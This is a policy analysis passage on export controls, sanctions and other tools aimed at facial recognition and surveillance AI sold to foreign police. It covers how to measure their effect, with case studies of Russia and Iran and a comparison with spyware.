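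In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to stop companies based in the EU from selling prohibited AI systems abroad, but negotiators left this out of the final law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved changes to the AI rules in June 2026. The changes were meant to simplify the rules, so they were unlikely to extend them to exports.

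The EU could extend its domestic bans to exports more easily for some products than for others. Its ban on live scanning restricts how police use a scanner, and they may still use it to look for a kidnapped child. An export ban on the scanner would treat foreign police more strictly than European ones, while a ban on selling it for misuse would depend on the buyer's promises. Software that guesses political opinions from faces has no permitted police use in the EU, so lawmakers could ban its export outright.

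The table compares the tools by how quickly they can affect a buyer, whether they can restrain a Chinese vendor, and whether they depend on the state where the police work.

| Tool | Speed | Reach over Chinese suppliers | Need for a willing importing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary due diligence and refusals to sell | Immediate, before the contract | Almost none | None |
| EU due diligence directive | From July 2029 | Only companies earning over €1.5 billion in the EU | None |
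| Limits on investment | Weeks to months | Some, if the company needs to raise money | None |
| Public purchasing bans | One to two years | Strong over sales to the government that imposes them, none over other sales | None |
| Loan conditions | Before the money is paid out | Strong if the borrower has no Chinese loan to turn to | High; the borrower must accept the terms |
| Victims' lawsuits abroad | Ten years or more | Almost none | Low, though much of the evidence is there |
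| Platforms' lawsuits | Six years from filing to judgment against NSO | Little, and only against companies that hack or copy data | None |
| Importing country's regulators and courts | Months for a regulator, years for courts | Full, because the rules bind the police | Complete |
| Extending the AI Act's bans to exports | Several years, as it needs new legislation | None | None |

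## Measuring whether a control worked

A government that blocks a sale of surveillance software to a foreign police force seldom finds out what the force did next. The police may have bought similar software elsewhere within a month, settled for a worse product two years later, or given up. Officials tend to judge a control by what exporters do, because they have the exporters' records. Researchers have hardly begun to measure how controls on facial recognition affect the police.

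### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a control worked would be a fall in the number of abusive police forces using the technology. They are hard to count because many ministries don't announce purchases, and a ministry that foreigners have criticised may stop publishing its tenders. Leaks help only a little. Biometric Update's *Leak reveals Western companies with face biometrics licenses from Russia’s NtechLab* describes a list of more than 1,100 entities in over 60 countries that had licences for NtechLab's FindFace software. Some were competitors studying it, so a name on the list does not prove that anyone used FindFace on a crowd.

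Demand also changes while the control is in force. Governments tend to tighten controls after a crackdown, which is when the police in question want more surveillance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten police forces a year in the restricted countries used to install face search, and that 14 a year do so after the control begins. The control seems to have failed. But if the number in similar unrestricted countries rose from ten to 18 over the same period, the restricted countries have four fewer than the trend would predict:

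(14 − 10) − (18 − 10) = −4

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the control. It also exaggerates the effect if vendors that lose customers in the restricted countries sell harder in unrestricted ones, because that would raise the 18.

A control's most likely effect is delay, which an analyst could measure as the time between a police tender and the first working search. But police projects run late for many reasons. Serbia's own data protection law held up face matching in Belgrade, and someone who looked only at the dates might have credited the delay to a foreign government's controls.

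A higher price could show that a control had made the software scarce. But police usually buy it in one contract with cameras, installation and maintenance, which rarely lists the software's price separately. Face matching also gets cheaper as models improve, so a successful control might only make the price fall more slowly than it does elsewhere, and detecting that would require a comparison.

Worse performance is easy to define but hard to observe, because police and vendors publish figures that can't be compared. For example, ComNews' *Искусственный интеллект NtechLab помог найти более 8 тысяч преступников в Новосибирской области* (2026) gives an accuracy of more than 99.9% for a police system in Siberia, but no false match rate or description of the images. To measure the difference, an analyst would have to run the software available to a restricted buyer and the software everyone else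 uses on the same images.

A firm's exit from a market is the easiest effect to confirm, because firms often announce it. If the government only wanted to keep its own companies out of the abuse, the exit is good evidence that the control worked. It is much weaker evidence that the control limited police surveillance, since the police may have replaced the firm before it left, as Pakistan did with Sandvine.

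### Who sells surveillance AI, and when governments buy it

The best data on the trade come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), for which Beraja, Kao and two colleagues collected cross-border deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources of a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies the report named and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them. This produced 1,636 deals. The main analysis uses the 1,488 among the world's 100 largest economies.

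China had the most deals, with 238 across 83 countries, followed by the United States with 211 across 57. To see whether this reflected a special strength in surveillance, the economists compared it with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. China was about 12 percentage points more likely to have a recorded AI deal with a given country than to sell it one of these other products, while other exporters were about 36 points less likely.

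Strong democracies, which are generally richer, averaged 18.2 surveillance AI deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Sales leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies only after allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other technologies, and even then by about three percentage points. China's AI exports leaned towards them by 22 points, although the margin of error is about 20 points either way. American exports showed no such lean.

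The most important result for licensing is that when an autocracy or weak democracy had an unusually turbulent year (one standard deviation above normal), its chance of making a surveillance AI deal with China in that same year rose by seven to ten percentage points. There was no rise in the years before or after, and none for strong democracies or for purchases from the United States. The simplest estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and the estimates that allow for each country's own trend only just reach it.

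If the finding is right, a licensing authority that reassesses a country once a year will often act too late. It would also mean that purchases rise in the same years that foreign governments are most likely to impose controls, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make even a useful control look worthless.

The data have several weaknesses for judging controls. They record announcements, so they miss secret deals and include systems that nobody finished. They give a value for only about 5% of the deals. The measure of unrest comes from news reports and counts investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests. American companies may also not announce their sales to autocracies, although the main comparisons hold with the United States excluded.

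Beraja and colleagues also found that, of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The quality of elections fell in countries that bought more during unrest. It fell by about as much when the supplier was American, though the estimate for American suppliers is less certain. The economists do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. They think a regime that wants more control both buys surveillance AI and weakens elections, and that it can buy from more than one country.

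They did not test any export control, and their data are poorly suited to doing so. More than half of the deals date from 2018 or later, so Chinese firms were probably announcing around 30 a year when the United States put Hikvision and its rivals on the Entity List in October 2019. With so few deals, comparing the two years before the listing with the two years after could not reliably detect a fall of less than about a third. The pandemic also began within months of the listing, which would make any fall harder to attribute to the control.

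### Inventories and studies of listed firms

Feldstein's 2019 index counted at least 75 countries that used AI surveillance. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) quotes the index's breakdown by type of government: 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the two groups in between. The index found city-wide platforms with a direct link to public security in 56 of the 75 countries. A 2022 edition counted 97 countries.

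An inventory like this shows where the technology has arrived, but it is a poor measure of whether a control worked because it doesn't record how much each country uses the technology. A country with one trial at an airport counts the same as one that watches its whole capital, and neither is likely to leave the list. Democracies may also rank high partly because their newspapers and procurement records are easier to search. The rise from 75 to 97 reflects both real spread and a longer search.

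Inventories of spyware customers are more informative because there are fewer sellers. Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or phone extraction tools between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. That concentration makes Israel's 2021 cut to its list of approved countries a useful case to study, but the inventory can't show what happened afterward because it records that a government bought a tool at some point and seldom when it stopped using it.

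Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva found that American suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers after a US listing, including customers that were unlisted. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers Chinese companies of all kinds, so it can't show whether surveillance firms fared differently. But it shows that a control can have large, measurable effects on exporters while its effect on the end user remains unknown. Hikvision's growth after its listing is consistent with that.

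### Russia since 2022

Western governments have put more pressure on Russia than on any other large user of facial recognition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 39 governments restricted exports to it, and processors were among the goods they most wanted to keep out. Moscow already had one of the world's largest facial recognition networks, so if broad hardware restrictions can weaken such a system, the effect should be visible there. Unlike most buyers, Russia also had several good software makers of its own.

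Most of the cameras were in place before the controls began. Moscow announced 160,000 cameras in 2017, of which just over 3,000 were connected to face recognition. The Moscow Times' *Moscow To Expand Metro Facial Recognition Network* (2021) reported that about 100,000 had face recognition and that the city had set aside more than $10 million for new ones in the metro. By October 2022 the mayor's office counted 213,000 cameras of all kinds.

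That month the city also sought new video surveillance contracts for more than 23.3 billion rubles, or €374 million, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (2022). The contracts were to run for five years and replace expired ones. If they covered all 213,000 cameras, they would cost about €350 per camera a year. Determining whether the sanctions had raised that price would require the same figure for the old contracts, adjusted for inflation and for what each contract included.

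Moscow's facial recognition software came from Russia and Belarus. Masri's March 2023 Reuters investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, found four products in the city's tender papers: FindFace from NtechLab, Luna from VisionLabs, FaceSDK from Tevian, and Kipod from the Belarusian company Synesis, which the EU had sanctioned in 2020. None of the four companies needed a Western licence to keep selling to Moscow.

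The systems were vulnerable to a chip cutoff because NtechLab and VisionLabs had used Nvidia graphics cards and Synesis had used Intel processors. Both American companies stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022. But Masri found at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products in Russian customs records from April to October that year, all through third parties, and at least 57 of them contained graphics processors. At least $457 million worth of Intel products arrived over the same months. The records do not show whether any of these chips went to the police. At the imaginary city's estimated rate of 17 gaming cards per 1,000 busy cameras, all of Moscow's cameras would need about 3,600 cards, which could fit in one lorry.

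In July 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) then sanctioned the software makers, NtechLab and Tevian, along with the Moscow police, the city's IT department and the company that had organised the software tenders. It froze any assets they had in the EU and barred Europeans from giving them money or other resources. The Council's grounds were that police had used the system to detain journalists and opposition activists and to find men avoiding the draft.

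Both companies had used workers on Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks, to help train their software. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reported that the platform was run by companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia and belonged to the Dutch arm of the Russian technology group Yandex. In the Bureau's *Online gig work is feeding Russia’s surveillance machine* (2024), Toloka replied that its European and American companies had never served the surveillance firms, and that a Russian subsidiary of Yandex had handled them. If so, the sanctions largely could not reach the arrangement, although European shareholders owned part of the group.

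NtechLab has grown since. www1.ru's *Russian AI developer NtechLab entered foreign markets and earned billions* (2026) reported record revenue of 2 billion rubles (about $25 million) for 2025, up 30% from 2024. The company worked in more than 70 Russian regions, had a third of the Moscow market and had begun selling in countries of the Global South. Its system started work in the Krasnodar region in September 2026, according to CNews' *Отечественные нейросети NtechLab усилят безопасность на Кубани* (2026). CNews reported in August that Tevian was expanding too, with help from a programme for small technology companies.

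One visible effect of the sanctions may be that NtechLab's parent company left the EU. Interfax's *Holding company of video analytics developer NtechLab redomiciled to Russia* (2025) reported that the parent had moved from Cyprus to a special zone in Kaliningrad, and that the register did not disclose the new parent's owners. Many Russian companies have made the same move, so the sanctions may not have been the cause. Either way, European officials now have less influence over the company and can find out less about it.

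Arrest counts give a less clear picture. Masri reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. In 2022, police detained at least 141 people before they could protest, according to the Russian rights group OVD-Info. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and 28 understood from officers that face recognition had flagged them. One of them, the activist Alexander Zharov, said in Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) that the state had "gained a new instrument of repression".

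Severe penalties and preventive detentions had made protests rarer, so a researcher who counted only arrests at protests, which fell after 2022, might have concluded that the system was failing. People also left the country, including Luba Krutenko, an architect who moved to Germany after a series of encounters with the police. In May 2022 officers were waiting on the platform when she returned to Moscow by train from a holiday. Three days later police detained her in the metro and told her that a camera at the ticket gate had recognised her. According to Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024), police were still using the system in March 2024 to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

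Official figures show detentions rising. ComNews quotes a regional minister in Novosibirsk, which has 5,000 connected cameras, as saying that NtechLab's software helped police detain almost 3,000 people in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. The figure for the first ten months of 2026 was about 4,000. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, claimed that Sfera, a system that began in Moscow's transport network and now works in 60 regions, had led to more than 30,000 detentions of wanted people in a year, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. In November 2026 President Putin credited Moscow's cameras with reducing crime, Lenta.ru reported.

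These officials have reasons to exaggerate, and Sobyanin was leading the ruling party's election list at the time. Their totals combine car thieves with anyone else on the federal wanted list, and a longer list would produce more detentions even if the software did not improve. Even so, such totals seem unlikely from a system short of chips, cameras or engineers. In December 2022 Moscow's transport department said that Sfera used technology from VisionLabs, a company that the EU's 2023 regulation did not list.

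Russia's experience is strong evidence that sanctions did not deny its police facial recognition, but much weaker evidence about whether they delayed it or raised its cost. Demand rose with the war, the draft and the March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue. The attack revived debate about the technology's security benefits, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends 1B on video surveillance purchases*. Without the sanctions, the government might have expanded the system sooner or more cheaply. In January 2025, www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development to create a video surveillance platform* described plans for a national platform that would use AI to analyse footage from regional cameras, at a cost of about 2 billion rubles. Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the platform would have come in 2023 if Nvidia had still been selling to Russia.

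Sanctions seem to have hurt parts of Russian industry that depend on foreign equipment and are hard to replace. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) reports that profit from sales at the chip maker Angstrem fell from 846 million rubles in 2024 to 16.5 million in 2025, and attributes the fall to debts and failed investments as well as sanctions. NtechLab had a record year at the same time. Its customers don't need Russian chips, because ordinary foreign ones are good enough and small enough to smuggle.

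The Russian result does not show what would happen in a country with no software industry. Such a country could not switch to a local vendor, though it could now buy from NtechLab.

### Iran

Iran has been under a broad American trade embargo since 1995, and since 2012 the EU has restricted exports to Iran of equipment for monitoring phones and the internet. Even a short easing of sanctions can matter for years. The nuclear deal eased many sanctions in January 2016, and the German broadcaster ARD later reported that Bosch had sold Iran about 8,000 security cameras between 2016 and 2018. Chinese companies also supplied cameras, and in December 2022 the United States put one of them, Tiandy, on the Entity List, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods.

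In April 2023 Iranian police announced that they would use cameras to find women who did not cover their hair. Two months later they said they had sent almost a million warning messages to women whom cameras had recorded unveiled in cars, sent 133,174 messages ordering people to stop using a vehicle for a time, and confiscated 2,000 cars. The police can trace a car's owner from its number plate, so much of this campaign did not need face matching. But UN investigators reported face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university in 2025.

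A study that counted only face recognition systems would have missed most of this. An evaluator needs to know what the police were trying to do, and whether they switched to a simpler tool when another became hard to get.

### Why spyware results may not carry over

Most of the evidence that controls can work comes from spyware, which is much easier to measure than surveillance AI. Outsiders can scan the internet for the servers that control spyware, which is how researchers saw Intellexa's network shrink after the 2024 sanctions and then return. Laboratories can also examine victims' phones. Face recognition is harder to detect because the server may sit on a closed police network that outsiders cannot scan, and someone a camera has recognised has no physical evidence for a laboratory to examine.

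Because spyware stops working as phone makers fix flaws, the loss of a vendor also shows sooner than it does with face matching.

| Evidence | Spyware | Face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deployments | Scans for servers, tests of victims' phones | Tenders, leaks and court files |
| Delay | Time until new infections appear after a flaw is fixed | Time from tender to first working search |
| Higher prices | Brokers publish what they pay for flaws | Usually hidden in larger contracts |
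| Worse performance | Attacks fail on updated phones | Needs a test on the same images |
| A firm's exit | Few firms, and customers may struggle to replace one | Many firms and free models |

Even good data on spyware can mislead about whether a control worked. In 2019 Crowdfense, a company that buys software flaws, offered up to $3 million for a way into a phone. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Export controls may have contributed a little to the increase, but Apple and Google had also made their phones much harder to break into.

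The spyware record is most relevant to face recognition that a vendor can switch off, such as searches of a private face database. A control's effect on these services would be weak evidence of its effect on a ministry that runs a permanent copy of the software on its own servers.

### Data to collect before a control starts

No one can reconstruct a baseline later if the tenders have disappeared and the people who wrote them have moved on. A government that wants to judge its control should collect these data before the rule takes effect, and again every year:

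- **Existing systems:** which police forces in the countries concerned already use face recognition, who supplied it, how many cameras it covers, and whether it searches live or recorded video.
- **Bids:** who competed for each police contract, including the losers, and at what price. This shows whether a refused buyer had another seller available.
- **Dates:** when each force issued its tender, signed the contract and made its first working search.
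- **Lost sales:** refusals, withdrawn applications and enquiries that exporters turned down themselves. EU licensing totals leave out the last group.
- **Accuracy:** how well the products and free models that a restricted buyer can get perform on one fixed set of street images.
- **Use against people:** court cases that rely on face recognition, counted by local lawyers, and detentions before protests. Police totals of "criminals caught" are no substitute.
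- **Other tools:** purchases of number-plate readers, phone extraction tools and gait recognition, in case the police switch.
- **Demand:** elections, protests, wars and new laws that would have changed what the police wanted to buy.
- **Comparison countries:** a group that the control does not cover, chosen in advance, with a written statement of what result would count as failure.
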